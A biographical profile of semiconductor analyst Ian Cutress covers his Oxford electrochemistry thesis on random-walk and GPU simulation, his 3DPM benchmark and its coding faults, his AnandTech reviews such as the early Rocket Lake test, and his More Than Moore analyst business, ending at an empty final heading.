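# Ian Cutress: from Oxford chemistry to AnandTech and More Than Moore

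## The academic record: doctoral research at Oxford

Ian Cutress is a British-trained computational chemist who became a reviewer of computer processors and then a semiconductor analyst. He began freelance writing for the technology site AnandTech in 2010, completed a DPhil (Oxford's name for a doctorate) in 2011, and founded the analyst firm More Than Moore in 2022. The DPhil was in chemistry, but much of the thesis is about making chemistry calculations run faster on particular computer hardware.

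Cutress wrote his thesis, *Algorithm Development in Computational Electrochemistry* (2011), in the research group of Richard Compton, an electrochemist with more than 1,600 papers according to his profile at St John's College, Oxford, *Professor Richard Compton*. Oxford's catalogue lists the thesis as *Algorithm development in computational chemistry*. It is about voltammetry, in which an experimenter changes the voltage at an electrode, measures the current, and works out from the shape of the curve how a chemical reaction proceeds.

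A CPU is a computer's general-purpose processor. A GPU, or graphics processor, has hundreds of simpler units that do the same small calculation on many numbers at once. A thread is one stream of instructions, and a processor that runs several threads at once can split a calculation among them.

### Why write a new simulator

The current at an electrode depends on how fast the reaction goes and also on how fast fresh molecules arrive, and the experimenter sees only the combined effect. So the chemist guesses a mechanism, computes the curve it would produce, and compares that with the measured one. Molecules arrive by diffusion, by convection (the liquid itself moving) and by migration (charged particles moving in an electric field). Most simulations ignore the last two, which leaves Fick's law of diffusion:

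∂c/∂t = D∇²c

Here c is concentration, t is time and D is the diffusion coefficient, a measure of how quickly the molecules spread. For a large flat electrode, this is a one-dimensional problem. A tiny disc has enough symmetry to need only two dimensions. An ellipse, a rectangle or a pair of discs side by side needs all three, which makes the problem harder to solve.

Electrochemists could already buy simulation software. Cutress tested COMSOL, a general engineering package, on problems with known answers. The current it calculated for a rotating disc in one dimension was off by 0.06%, and errors in two dimensions mostly stayed under 0.5%. In three dimensions the errors were much larger. For a disc ten micrometres across, the default mesh gave a current 63% too low, and a mesh that Cutress refined by hand up to the memory limit still gave one 18.5% too low.

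This verdict applies to COMSOL on an ordinary desktop of about 2010, where memory was limited. Cutress named a machine with 3.25 GiB of memory running 32-bit Windows XP, and going from two dimensions to three can increase a single grid of numbers from 360 kilobytes to 108 megabytes. He also acknowledged that another group had matched experimental results with the same package by first tuning the mesh on a problem with a known answer.

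Cutress used the explicit finite difference method for his own three-dimensional solver, although electrochemists mostly avoided it. The method lays a grid over the solution and computes each point's next concentration from the current values at that point and its six neighbours. The time steps have to be tiny to keep the calculation stable, so it is very slow on one CPU thread. But each new value can be computed independently of the other new values, which suits a GPU. By his figures, a high-end Intel desktop CPU of 2011 peaked at 130 billion arithmetic operations a second and Nvidia's GTX 580 graphics card at 1,581 billion. However, fetching a number from the card's main memory takes 400 to 600 times as long as an addition, so the programmer has to give the GPU other work in the meantime.

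### The random walk

Grid methods treat concentration as a smooth quantity, which stops making sense when the solution holds so few molecules that the current arrives as separate electrons. For those cases, *Electrochemical random-walk theory* (Cutress, Dickinson and Compton, 2011) uses random-walk simulation, which imitates diffusion by moving each particle in small steps of random direction. Electrochemists already knew of the method, but Britz's textbook on digital simulation had called it "interesting but hardly recommended", largely because it was slow.

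The version in the thesis first removes the units. Lengths become multiples of the electrode's radius r, and time becomes τ = Dt/r², so one run applies to a whole family of experiments. Concentration becomes the number of particles in a cube with sides of length r. The program then sets up a box with the electrode in its floor. The side walls and ceiling are 6√τ beyond the electrode, where τ is the time at the end of the run, far enough that the reaction's effects should never reach them. The program places particles at random throughout the box, all in state A, and starts moving them.

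Every step has the same length, √(6Δτ), which is the root-mean-square distance a diffusing particle covers in three dimensions during the time step Δτ. In the simplest case, a particle that lands on the electrode changes from A to B and adds one electron to the count. A particle that hits the insulating floor around the electrode bounces. One that leaves through a side wall comes back in through the opposite wall, and if it is in state B, the box was too small. The electron count in each time step gives the current. With few particles the current is very jagged, so Cutress smoothed the curve by averaging neighbouring points, but warned that too wide an average destroys its shape.

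Cutress tested six step sizes against the Shoup–Szabo equation, an established formula for the current at a disc. The measure of misfit fell from 32,485 at Δτ = 0.1 to 6.0 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.06 at 10⁻⁶, but the run at 10⁻⁴ took 129 seconds and the run at 10⁻⁶ took 3.7 hours. He settled on 10⁻⁴. He also worried about the random numbers, since the generator built into some compilers repeats after 32,768 draws and earlier electrochemical papers had not named the generator they used. His GPU code used one with a period of about 2¹⁹⁰.

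The program must also choose the direction of each step. Earlier electrochemical random walks let a particle move only along the x, y or z axis. To allow any direction, the program has to pick a point on a sphere so that patches of equal area have an equal chance. Drawing two evenly random angles, like a latitude and a longitude, would crowd the points towards the poles. The cap above z = 0.9 on a sphere of radius 1 has 5% of the surface, but it would get about 14% of the steps if every latitude were equally likely.

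What Cutress calls the trigonometric method avoids this. In units of the step length, it goes:

1. Draw z uniformly from −1 to 1.
2. Draw an angle a uniformly from 0 to 2π.
3. Set r = √(1 − z²), which here means the radius of the sphere's cross-section at height z.
4. Move the particle by (r cos a, r sin a, z).

Appendix B of the thesis proves that choosing the height z and the angle uniformly spreads points evenly over a sphere. A thin horizontal slice of a sphere of radius R, at height z and with thickness dz, has circumference 2π√(R² − z²), which shrinks towards the pole. The surface also leans further inward towards the pole, so the strip of surface on the slice has width R dz/√(R² − z²), which grows. The square roots cancel when the two are multiplied, leaving an area of 2πR dz. Slices of equal thickness therefore have equal area at any height, so a uniform z gives each slice its proper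 share of the points, and a uniform angle spreads them evenly around it.

Cutress credited this method to a 1996 online note by Sheng-Te and Marsaglia. He timed it against five alternatives, and the comparison later led to 3DPM, his benchmark (a fixed program for comparing the speed of processors). The speeds below are in millions of moves per second.

| Method | How it picks a direction | One Xeon thread | 16 Xeon threads | GTX 460 GPU |
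|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigonometric | Random height and random angle | 25.9 | 230.6 | 13,602.9 |
| Cosine | Two angles, one weighted to correct the crowding | 8.2 | 96.4 | 7,291.7 |
| Normal-deviate | Three bell-curve random numbers, scaled to the sphere | 3.3 | 41.7 | 4,951.6 |
| Hypercube rejection | Random points in a cube, keeping only those inside the sphere | 4.4 | 67.1 | 145.3 |
| Two-dimensional rejection | Random points in a square, keeping only those inside the circle | 11.5 | 157.5 | 249.8 |
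| Bipyramidal | One of six moves along the axes | 25.9 | 230.8 | 6,138.9 |

### How much faster?

With the trigonometric method, the GTX 460 made about 13,603 million moves a second. This was 59 times as fast as the 16-thread, dual-Xeon workstation and 526 times as fast as one Xeon thread.

In the thesis abstract, Cutress gives a much bigger number, "up to a factor 4000". His conclusions give the two speeds behind it: thirteen billion moves a second, against three million from "previous methods". He doesn't say which previous method, but the only match in the table is the normal-deviate method on a single CPU thread, which ran at 3.3 million on the Xeon and 3.1 million on an older Athlon. So the factor of 4,000 seems to compare the fastest algorithm on a GPU with the slowest algorithm on one thread. Changing the algorithm accounts for a factor of about 8, and changing the hardware for a factor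 of 526. This is an odd baseline, because the earlier electrochemical work that Cutress was improving on used the bipyramidal method, which ran at 25.9 million moves a second on the same Xeon thread. Compared with that, the fastest GPU result is about 525 times faster.

Even the figure of 59 is a best case, because Cutress removed the boundary checks for the timing test. He did so because different simulations hit their walls and electrodes at different rates. In real voltammetry runs, a GTX 460 managed 6.5 to 7.1 billion moves a second, about half the speed in the table, and he put the gain over a 16-thread workstation at 20 times or more. For a chemist buying hardware in 2011, 20 was the useful figure, and it was still very good given that Cutress priced a GTX 460 at £100 and a 16-thread machine at £1,800.

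The two rejection methods performed very poorly on the GPU, which runs threads in batches of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. A random point in a cube lands inside the sphere about 52% of the time, so the chance that all 32 threads succeed on the first try is about one in a billion. On average a batch needs about six tries, and the threads that finish early sit idle until the last one succeeds.

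That explains a slowdown of several times, but the hypercube method ran 94 times slower than the trigonometric one. It was also slower on the GTX 460 than on a much weaker Nvidia card, the Quadro FX 580, which ran 318 million moves a second. Cutress attributed this to the GTX 460 working in half-batches, which adds a long delay whenever a rejection occurs. He may well be right, but he reports no test that would rule out a problem in the code.

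In an earlier paper, *Using graphics processors to facilitate explicit digital electrochemical simulation*, Cutress and Compton (2010) made a smaller claim with a much clearer baseline. They applied the explicit grid method to elliptical electrodes and found that a mid-range GPU was five times as fast as a 16-thread workstation, at an eighth of the cost. The thesis lists times of about 30 hours on one CPU thread, five and a half hours on 16, and 63 minutes on a GTX 280 card. It gives the gain over one thread as 26.93 times, but the printed times divide to 28.5. The cost comparison leaves out the computer needed to run the card.

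The grid method's speedup was only fivefold, compared with 20-fold or more for the random walk, probably partly because it needs more precision. It requires about 15 significant figures, and the GTX 280 did that kind of arithmetic at an eighth of its normal rate. The cheaper Quadro FX 580 could keep only seven figures. Partway through the run, the changes in concentration became too small to register at that precision, the simulated diffusion stopped, and Cutress threw out the results. The grid method also repeatedly fetches neighbouring values from memory, while a particle on a simple random walk needs only its own position.

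In the 2010 paper, an elliptical electrode with one axis three-quarters the length of the other gives a current within about 1% of that from a perfectly circular electrode of the same area, so a chemist can't confirm an electrode's shape from the current alone.

### Thallium on silver

In *Nanoparticle-electrode collision processes* (2011), Cutress, Rees and colleagues also used the random walk to investigate why two sets of experiments had given different results. Silver nanoparticles drifting in a thallium solution picked up a layer of thallium when they bumped into an electrode, in contacts lasting 1 to 10 milliseconds. In earlier experiments, ultrasound had driven larger particles against an electrode for only 1 to 10 microseconds, and nobody had detected any charge passing. The researchers examined whether contact time and particle size could explain the difference.

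They replaced each silver sphere, 45 nanometres in radius, with a flat disc of the same surface area, 90 nanometres in radius. They divided the disc into a grid of sites, each big enough for one thallium ion. Ions stuck to empty sites and bounced off full ones. Cutress reports in the thesis that, at the experimental concentration of 10 millimolar, the disc filled completely in 78.6 microseconds, with error bounds of 75.1 and 88.7. The first half took only about 24 microseconds. The last 1% took nearly 14, because very few empty sites were left.

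So a full layer takes roughly eight times as long to form as the longest ultrasonic contact lasts, but it forms easily within the shortest natural one. That supports the explanation, though only loosely. In the same model, a 45-nanometre particle gains a quarter of a layer in about 10 microseconds, so short contact can't fully explain the missing signal, and particle size must also contribute. The thesis also gives inconsistent times for full coverage. A table lists 81.3 microseconds, while the conclusion to that part gives "ca. 10⁻³ s", more than ten times as long. Cutress was estimating an order of magnitude with a model that flattens a sphere and ignores the stirring caused by the particle's own motion, so the decimal places aren't reliable.

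### The nine papers

Appendix C lists nine journal papers from 2009 to 2011, eight of them research and one a review of microwave-assisted electroanalysis. Cutress is the first author of all nine and Compton the last, and four have no other authors. The papers mostly report simulations. In the thesis, Cutress credits the thallium experiments to Neil Rees and YiGe Zhou, and the measurements on paired electrodes to colleagues at Oxford and Bath.

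This is strong evidence of training. Cutress could turn a physical problem into an algorithm, check it against a known formula, time it on several machines and notice when a cheap card was silently giving wrong answers. The programming itself is harder to judge because the appendices contain no source code. A reader can rebuild the random walk from the equations, but can't check whether the CPU version, which was slower than the GPU version, was as good as it could have been. Cutress's skill at timing his own chemistry code also doesn't show how well or how fairly he would later test other people's processors.

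## The published tests: AnandTech, 2010 to 2022

AnandTech was a technology site known for long, detailed reviews of computer hardware. Anand Lal Shimpi founded it in 1997 and ran it until 2014. Cutress wrote for it for over a decade, and his farewell post, *From There to Here, and Beyond*, dated 18 February 2022, is the fullest account of that time (Cutress, 2022).

Cutress came to hardware through competitive overclocking, in which people push processors past their rated speed to set records. He met one of AnandTech's writers at an overclocking event. In 2010 Rajinder Gill, the senior motherboard editor, suggested that Lal Shimpi hire him as a freelancer. Cutress wrote news at first, then took over Gill's role when Gill left. He reviewed motherboards, the main circuit boards of computers, for about five years, starting with the launch of Intel's Sandy Bridge processors in early 2011. After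 Lal Shimpi left, the new editor-in-chief, Ryan Smith, hired Cutress full-time, and he became Senior CPU Editor.

By then Cutress did much more than test boards. He reviewed processors, went to engineering conferences such as Hot Chips, visited companies and interviewed executives. He travelled more than 200,000 miles in 2019. The last pieces he prepared for the site were a review of AMD's Rembrandt laptop processors and an interview with Raja Koduri, who led Intel's graphics business. He also recalls talking AMD into a better price for its 64-core Threadripper the evening before the announcement. He is the only source for this, and he gives no figures.

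### A thesis turned into a benchmark

The 3DPM test in Cutress's reviews came from his thesis. He took the six ways of choosing a random direction that he had timed at Oxford and made them into a program he could run on any PC processor.

The 2016 version moves 100,000 particles 1,000 steps each, repeats this until at least 20 seconds have passed, and divides the number of moves by the time. On one thread of an Intel chip, the trigonometric method finished nine rounds in 21.29 seconds, which is 42.3 million moves a second. The program does the same for the other five methods and adds the six speeds, which gives the fastest methods the most weight. On an AMD Athlon X4 845, the physically crudest method, which moves particles along the x, y and z axes, made up the largest share of the total, about a third, while the normal-deviate method made up only 7%.

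In *AMD Carrizo Part 2*, a review of that Athlon, Cutress (2016) acknowledged that Version 1 was rough but argued that it resembled the code that scientists without computer science training write. This defence is reasonable, since plenty of laboratory software is like that, but it holds only if the faults are typical and don't disadvantage one company's chips more than another's.

### Threads fighting over memory

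bronxzv, Schmide and DrMrLordX, in *3DPM*, a long discussion on AnandTech's forum, tried to work out what was wrong with it. bronxzv suspected a problem with cache, the small, fast memory close to a processor's cores. The clue was that version 1 gained far too much speed from Hyper-Threading, Intel's name for running two threads on one core. The second thread mostly uses time that the first one wastes, so a huge gain suggests that the first one was wasting a lot. Nobody could look inside to check, because Cutress no longer had the source code.

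Processors move data into cache in blocks called lines, typically 64 bytes long. Suppose two threads on different cores each keep a running total, and both totals sit in the same line. Neither thread needs the other's total, but the hardware tracks whole lines. Whenever one core writes its total, the other core's copy goes out of date, and that core has to fetch the line again. Programmers call this false sharing. *Hardware Implementation of Shared Memory*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, reports a tenfold slowdown in a small test.

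Cutress, who posts on the forum as borandi, rewrote the benchmark from scratch in 2016 and shared the code. In the new version, each thread creates its own particles, and the threads' totals sit 64 numbers apart in memory. That is 512 bytes, or eight cache lines, so no two totals share a line. His explanation in the Athlon review was slightly off, because he described threads queueing to read a shared line. Several cores can read copies of the same line at once. Writing to the line causes the problem, though the same fix works in either case.

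Essence_of_War, DrMrLordX and borandi, later in *3DPM*, discussed the results as the new version took shape. Cutress posted these totals, in millions of moves a second:

| Processor | Version 1 | 2016 beta of version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Athlon X4 845 | 151.84 | 401.60 | +164% |
| Intel Core i3-6100TE | 268.04 | 348.14 | +30% |
| Intel Core i7-4558U | 281.75 | 414.48 | +47% |
| Intel Core i7-6700K | 795.13 | 1,021.98 | +29% |
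| Intel Core i7-3960X | 667.56 | 1,117.49 | +67% |

The Core i3 beat the Athlon by 77% in version 1, but the Athlon won by 15% in version 2. Cutress was pleased to see a $70 AMD chip beat a $117 Intel one, though he noted that the AMD chip was rated at 65 watts and the Intel chip at 35. The two fastest processors also swapped places, but that result is less reliable because Cutress ran the i7-3960X on his work computer with other programs open. Anyone who had used version 1 to choose between the Athlon and the Core i3 would have picked the slower chip for well-written code.

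It's harder to tell how much of the change came from false sharing, because Cutress also switched to a newer compiler and removed a boundary from the simulation, and he posted no test that changed one thing at a time. The individual scores suggest that the other changes mattered too. In version 1 the cosine method beats hypercube rejection on all five processors, the same order as in the thesis, and in version 2 hypercube rejection wins on all five. But the thesis had the cosine method ahead even on a single thread, where false sharing can't happen, so its ranking of methods on CPUs probably depended partly on how Cutress had written them.

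The code could also be made much faster. DrMrLordX's Java version made 141 million trigonometric moves a second on an AMD 7700K, while an early build of Cutress's rewrite made 62 million on the same chip.

AnandTech also kept the old version. In the Athlon review, Cutress printed version 1 scores among the "legacy" tests and acknowledged that version's "coding issues". Readers could therefore compare a new chip with years of stored results, although the comparison included a known fault. Version 2.1 followed in February 2017, with a warning that its scores weren't comparable with those from version 2.0.

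### The AVX-512 version

A second form of version 2.1 used instructions chosen by hand for particular processors. AVX-512 instructions apply one operation to 512 bits of data at a time, enough for sixteen numbers of the size 3DPM uses, while the older AVX2 instructions handle eight. A random walk suits both, much as it suited the GPUs in the thesis.

Cutress (2021), in *Intel Rocket Lake (14nm) Review*, explained that a former Intel engineer who specialised in AVX-512 had written this version for both sets of instructions. Intel's new desktop chips won easily because they could run AVX-512 and the AMD chips in the comparison could not.

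In July 2021 a reader called mode_13h objected to this in the comments on an AnandTech server review. mode_13h argued that if an expert had put more work into the AVX-512 code than into the AVX2 code, the chart reflected that extra work as well as the hardware, and readers couldn't separate the two. mode_13h wanted AnandTech to use the test only to compare chips with the same instructions until somebody had tuned both versions equally. Other readers defended the test. Dolda2000 pointed out that some real programs benefit enormously from AVX-512, and that running several benchmarks would be pointless if they all scaled alike.

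Cutress had already addressed this in his reviews, where he wrote that AMD had a copy of the code, "to keep things honest", and had proposed no changes. mode_13h called this an excuse, and it is a weak answer. AMD may have looked at the AVX2 code and found nothing to improve, or it may have decided that a chip without AVX-512 would lose anyway and that the code wasn't worth its engineers' time. But mode_13h was wrong to write that Cutress had given the code to Intel to optimise, since by Cutress's account the engineer had already left Intel. No one in the discussion showed that the AVX2 half was badly written.

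Some of the gap could well be real. In the forum discussion with Essence_of_War and others, a member called The Stilt compiled the public 2016 code twice for an Intel Skylake-X processor and ran both builds on one thread at a fixed speed. The AVX2 build scored 189 and the AVX-512 build 228, a gain of 20% without hand-tuning. An expert should get more, because compilers miss many chances to use wide instructions. The public code also generates large unsigned integers and converts them to fractions. Unlike AVX2, AVX-512 can do this conversion directly for a whole batch of numbers.

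Publishing the tuned code, as mode_13h asked, would have settled the question. Without it, the test is decent evidence that someone with a carefully optimised random walk should have bought a chip with AVX-512 in 2021, but poor evidence of how large the advantage was.

### Are the directions biased?

Schmide had a different complaint, that 3DPM doesn't choose directions evenly. In July 2025, DrMrLordX and Schmide returned to the code in *3DPM*, where Schmide again argued that the original algorithm was flawed because its points bunch up towards the poles of the sphere.

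This is wrong for Cutress's trigonometric routine, which picks a random height, as in the thesis. Schmide's example picks a random latitude, which does cause bunching. Schmide also warned against drawing three random coordinates and scaling them to length one, since that favours the corners of a cube, but the hypercube routine's rejection step prevents this.

But the beta code does contain a routine that fails, and it is the one for two-dimensional rejection, which Cutress labelled "PolarReject". The correct method picks a random point inside a circle of radius 1, at distance s from the centre. That single point fixes the whole step:

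height = 1 − 2s²

horizontal distance = 2s√(1 − s²)

The squares of these two always add up to 1, so every step has the same length. Cutress's routine has two mistakes. It draws a new random number for the height, so the height no longer depends on the horizontal distance. It also uses 2s√(1 − s) for the horizontal distance, because the code has already taken a square root it shouldn't have. The steps therefore vary in length from almost nothing to about 1.26. Averaged over many steps, the particles spread vertically at the right rate, but at only 60% of that rate along each of the two horizontal directions.

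The program's built-in check can't catch this fault. It prints the distance between the particles' average final position and their starting point, which stays close to zero because the faulty steps are as likely to go left as right, and up as down.

The error hardly matters for comparing processors, because every chip does the same wrong work and the score only counts moves. It matters a little for comparing the six methods, because the faulty routine uses an extra random number and at least one extra square root, which probably makes it slower than the correct one. It would matter a great deal to a chemist who copied the code to simulate diffusion. Cutress's list of changes for version 2.1 doesn't mention a fix.

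The 2025 posters were more interested in speed. One compiled the 2016 code with a free compiler and beat what the poster took to be Cutress's hand-optimised program by 10% in total, but lost on three of the six methods. Another, MS_AT, warned that one of the compiler settings gains speed by relaxing the rules of arithmetic, and suggested checking that the answers were still right. The code contained no explicit AVX-512 instructions, so the comparison did not settle the 2021 argument.

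### The early Rocket Lake review

Reviewers normally get a new processor and technical information from its maker, and agree to publish nothing before a set date. For Intel's Rocket Lake family that date was 30 March 2021, but Cutress published a full set of results on 5 March in *Intel Core i7-11700K Review* (2021).

AnandTech had signed such an agreement with Intel, but some shops had begun selling the chips early, and AnandTech bought an i7-11700K for €394 before tax. Cutress held that the agreement covered what Intel had told AnandTech, not what AnandTech could measure on a chip it had bought. He notified Intel before publishing, and Intel replied that it had no comment.

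Intel had designed the chip's core for a manufacturing process called 10nm, which couldn't deliver the high speeds that desktop processors need. So Intel redrew the design for its older 14nm process, which made the core bigger and increased its power use. The new top desktop chips had eight cores, down from ten in the previous generation. To make up for this, Intel promised up to 19% more work per clock cycle.

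Cutress tested the promise by comparing the chip with its eight-core predecessor, the i7-10700K, on SPEC, an industry-standard set of programs. On a single thread, the new chip was 22% faster at calculations with decimals and 18.5% faster at calculations with whole numbers. With all threads running, the gains were 16.2% and 5.8%. He concluded that Intel's figure was technically correct but needed a major caveat. These results slightly understate the gain in work per clock cycle, which was what Intel had promised, because the new chip's clock ran about 2% slower. Games gained very little, and some ran slower than on the older chip.

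The most alarming result came from the AVX-512 version of 3DPM. The chip, which Intel rated at 125 watts, drew up to 292 watts and briefly reached 104°C, even under a 1.8-kilogram copper cooler with a very loud fan. Cutress also measured roughly 130 to 155 watts in ordinary work and up to 225 watts in a heavier AVX2 program. He judged AMD's competing chip faster and much more efficient, but because of a severe chip shortage, he advised readers to buy whatever they could find at a reasonable price.

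The review drew 541 comments, compared with 279 for the official launch review. The first called it "a welcome surprise". Another reader, terroradagio, asked whether people just sat at their computers running AVX benchmarks all day. On the Overclockers UK forum, posters in the thread *Can you find better ones?* complained about the unfamiliar cooler, the older graphics card and the unfinished firmware, and one called the review biased. Another noted that only AVX-512 code had pushed the power so high, as Cutress had made clear in the review.

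The complaint about firmware was partly justified. On 14 March Cutress added results from a second motherboard with newer microcode, the low-level instructions that Intel supplies for its processors. Performance improved by about 1.8% in general tests and about 3% in games. The delay in reaching the largest cache fell from 50.9 clock cycles to 45.1. In 3DPM the chip peaked at 276 watts and then settled at 225. Cutress published the old and new results together, and the verdict did not change. On launch day AnandTech concluded that moving a finished design back to an older process "doesn't really work", although it called the attempt a laudable experiment.

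Buying this chip at retail gave AnandTech more freedom than usual, but its test bench still depended on the industry. In the review, AnandTech thanked Nvidia, Corsair, ADATA and several other companies for providing hardware. It left out the name of the first motherboard because the agreement with Intel still covered that board.

### After AnandTech

In his farewell post eleven months later, Cutress wrote that he was moving to a mix of public and behind-the-scenes work, "as well as continued consulting". "Continued" suggests that he was already consulting while he wrote for AnandTech, but he named no clients. Smith replied in the comments that the site would look for a new managing editor to replace him. AnandTech closed in August 2024, though its forum stayed open.

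Outsiders can still check much of this work. The 11700K review lists the memory, the cooler and both microcode versions, so anyone with the same chip can run POV-Ray, the AVX2 program Cutress used, and see whether the chip draws more than 200 watts. Anyone who can read C++ can find the mistake in the 2016 particle code. Readers can also repeat the ordinary version of the test, but they have to trust the tuned AVX-512 code behind Intel's easiest win.

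## The business and publishing record: More Than Moore since 2022

Cutress founded More Than Moore in 2022, the year he left AnandTech. The name plays on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, mostly because engineers keep making them smaller. "More than Moore" is the industry's phrase for gains that come from methods other than shrinking transistors, such as joining several small chips in one package or moving data by light instead of through copper.

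The fullest description of the business is a speaker biography that RAISE Summit, an AI conference, published in 2025. According to the biography, Cutress advises semiconductor companies on strategy, technical questions and the business outlook, regularly consults for several institutional investors, and has made content for companies. It lists him as Chief Analyst and describes More Than Moore as an "independent analyst firm". "Independent" here means that Cutress works outside the large research firms, and doesn't rule out payment from the companies he covers.

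The advice is private, so outsiders can judge only what he publishes. The YouTube videos are free, and viewers can support them by buying merchandise, using shopping links that earn a commission, or joining his Patreon from $1.50 a month. The newsletter has both free and paid articles. In late 2025, according to the *More Than Moore* page on Reletter, a newsletter directory, the article on Nvidia's quarterly results was free to read, but the ones on AMD and Arm were for paying subscribers.

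### The videos

TechTechPotato, Cutress's YouTube channel, is older than the firm. LunarCrush, a site that tracks social media, lists a video from 29 October 2020, almost sixteen months before he left AnandTech. In it, he discusses AMD's quarterly results and its $35 billion deal to buy Xilinx, which made reprogrammable chips.

Some of Cutress's videos are short technical lessons. In June 2021 he explained a feature of DDR5, then the newest kind of computer memory, that journalists and even memory makers' marketing teams had misunderstood. Heat or a cosmic ray can flip a stored bit, and DDR5's "on-die" correction fixes such errors only inside the memory chip. Memory with full error correction also sends extra check bits with the data, so the processor can catch errors that happen on the way. Buyers who need full error correction still have to pay for it.

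Cutress also films factory tours and a numbered interview series, Ian Interviews, and discusses the news with George Cozma of the technical site Chips and Cheese on The Tech Poutine. An April 2024 tour of Intel's Oregon factory, where Intel had installed a $350 million machine for printing very fine patterns on silicon, drew the most "engagements" of any video in LunarCrush's list. It had 212,000 by that measure of audience activity.

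The AI Hardware Show, on the same channel, is about chips for running and training AI models. Cutress presents it with Sally Ward-Foxton, a journalist at the trade publication EE Times. In January 2024 they discussed chips from Intel, AMD, Qualcomm, Alibaba and two start-ups, including a couple that were being phased out. In December 2025 they compared Nvidia's and AMD's plans for training chips with the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and Chinese chips from Huawei and Biren.

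The channel had 143,000 followers in February 2026, 6.7% more than a year earlier, but most of them don't watch every video. The 47-minute *Mark Papermaster, AMD CTO / Ian Interviews #47* (2026) had 2,960 views when a site that indexes executive interviews recorded the count.

### The newsletter and its writers

Cutress was the sole author of eleven of the twelve articles in the More Than Moore newsletter's Substack archive from 20 February to 8 April 2024, and Cozma wrote the other. Six of Cutress's articles were interviews or question sessions, mostly with company leaders.

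By June 2025 this had changed. Of the ten newest articles on More Than Moore's front page, Ryan Smith, Cutress's former editor at AnandTech, wrote three alone and three with Cutress. Cutress wrote only two alone, one of them a technical piece on Fujitsu's next data-centre processor. The other two were guest articles by Jon Martin, on American subsidies for chip factories, and Glenn K. Lockwood, on Nvidia's annual conference. Six of the ten were about quarterly results.

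Gavin Bonshor, a former senior editor at AnandTech, also writes for the newsletter. Ben's Bites, an AI news site, featured his analysis of a research paper about stacking memory directly on top of a GPU. Memory for AI chips normally sits beside the processor. Putting it on top shortens the distance data has to travel but makes the heat harder to remove.

Reletter lists Cutress, Smith and Bonshor as the newsletter's authors, and Cutress was still publishing interviews there in 2026. The listing doesn't show who else, if anyone, does the consulting. Smith writes a good part of the newsletter's financial analysis, so the byline matters when attributing an opinion to Cutress.

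### The SiFive report

As of June 2025, the first article in the newsletter's list of its most popular pieces was *The Risk of RISC-V: What's Going on at SiFive?*, published under Cutress's sole byline on 24 October 2023. RISC-V is an instruction set, the set of commands that a processor can execute. Companies can use it for free, while Arm charges for its instruction set. The inventors of RISC-V founded SiFive, which designs processor cores for other companies to build into their chips.

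Cutress's sources, people familiar with SiFive, put the job losses at between 100 and more than 300, according to SiliconANGLE's *RISC-V startup SiFive lets go 20% of its workforce* (2023). They also indicated that SiFive was dropping its ready-made cores and would mostly design custom ones. This claim was more worrying for customers, because a chipmaker may spend years building products around a core and needs its designer to keep supporting it.

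SiFive confirmed the job cuts the same day. The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the chip industry, quotes co-founder Krste Asanović as saying they affected approximately 20% of the workforce. eeNews Analog's *SiFive lays off 20% of staff, re-aligns business* (2023) put that at about 130 jobs, which is within Cutress's range, near the bottom, and implies that SiFive had about 650 employees. Cutress's sources gave a much better idea of the scale than SiFive's website, where SiliconANGLE had found numbers suggesting a little over 200 employees, which would have made a 20% cut only about 40 people.

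The report also caught most industry pundits unprepared, according to Huntley (2023) in *RISC-V Pioneer SiFive Takes Stock, Realigns, Moves Forward*.

The claim about ready-made cores has held up badly. SiFive replied that it remained focused on its four product groups. Two days later, in SiFive's *The Road Ahead* (2023), chief executive Patrick Little complained of "misplaced speculation" and wrote that the commitment to all four was unchanged. His denial is weak evidence, since a company in trouble might well write the same thing, and SiFive had already qualified its commitment by telling reporters that standard products would continue where they made business sense.

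But later evidence supports Little. Ronco, a SiFive representative, told Jon Peddie Research that customers want standard cores with adjustable options, and that SiFive had put less effort into custom instructions in some areas. That is hard to reconcile with SiFive having given up ready-made cores for custom work. SiFive has since raised $400 million for data-centre technology, according to the blog post *SiFive's $400M Round Is About More Than Chips*.

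Cutress was right about the layoffs and apparently wrong about the products. The people who lost their jobs may have seen their own projects end and assumed that the whole line had ended. Other outlets then exaggerated the story. SiliconANGLE stated the discontinuation as fact in its opening, and only further down wrote that the company was "believed" to have done it. AleksandarK's article for the hardware site TechPowerUp was titled *SiFive to Lay Off Hundreds of Staff Amid Changing RISC-V Market Dynamics*, but its text gave the number as 120 to 130.

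Cutress seems to have kept his access after the episode. In January 2026 he published an interview with Asanović about the history of RISC-V and the founding of SiFive.

### A one-dollar bet

Cutress's own reasoning is easier to follow in *An Interview with Pat Gelsinger (2026)*, because Gelsinger argues back. Gelsinger used to run Intel and now invests in start-ups through Playground Global, including xLight, which is developing a new light source for chip factories.

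The most advanced chip factories print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Light with a shorter wavelength could print finer patterns, and Gelsinger expects factories to use it in production within ten years. Cutress doubts he will see that in his lifetime, and bet a dollar against it.

One of his reasons is "stochastics", the random variation in how many photons land on each spot. A photon with half the wavelength carries twice the energy, so it takes half as many photons to deliver the same amount of energy. This raises the random variation relative to the total by about 41%, and more features come out wrong.

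Cutress also objected that light of such short wavelengths is hard to reflect. EUV machines use mirrors because lenses absorb the light, but some light is lost at each mirror. With ten mirrors, about 2.8% of the light gets through if each reflects 70%, but only 0.1% if each reflects 50%.

Gelsinger's answer was more power and better materials. xLight plans to use a free-electron laser, which makes light by sending fast electrons through a series of magnets. Gelsinger expects it to deliver more than 2,000 watts, compared with 500 or 600 in today's EUV machines. The extra power would help with the random variation, but new mirror materials are still only a hope. Gelsinger has a financial stake in xLight because his firm has invested in it.

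Cutress then discussed another start-up, which wants to print with X-rays. An EUV machine exposes about 150 wafers (the discs of silicon that become chips) an hour. He calculated that a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces X-rays, could expose at most 40 a day, 90 times slower. This is a strong objection to using a synchrotron, but it doesn't settle the bet, because a free-electron laser is a different and much brighter source. He gave only the result in the interview, so readers can't check his assumptions there.

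Based on these arguments, Cutress is more likely to win a bet about mass production within ten years. His prediction of "not in my lifetime" is much stronger, and he offered little extra support for it.

They also disagreed about how to judge AI chips. Gelsinger expects buyers to compare chips by how many tokens (the small pieces of text a language model produces) they generate per second and per watt. Cutress argued that buyers should ask what the output is worth, because the number of tokens doesn't matter if they are useless. His examples were code, which companies pay for because it speeds up their engineers, and IBM, which uses AI output in its consulting business. Gelsinger replied that AI agents were already taking over routine office work too.

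### Clients and coverage
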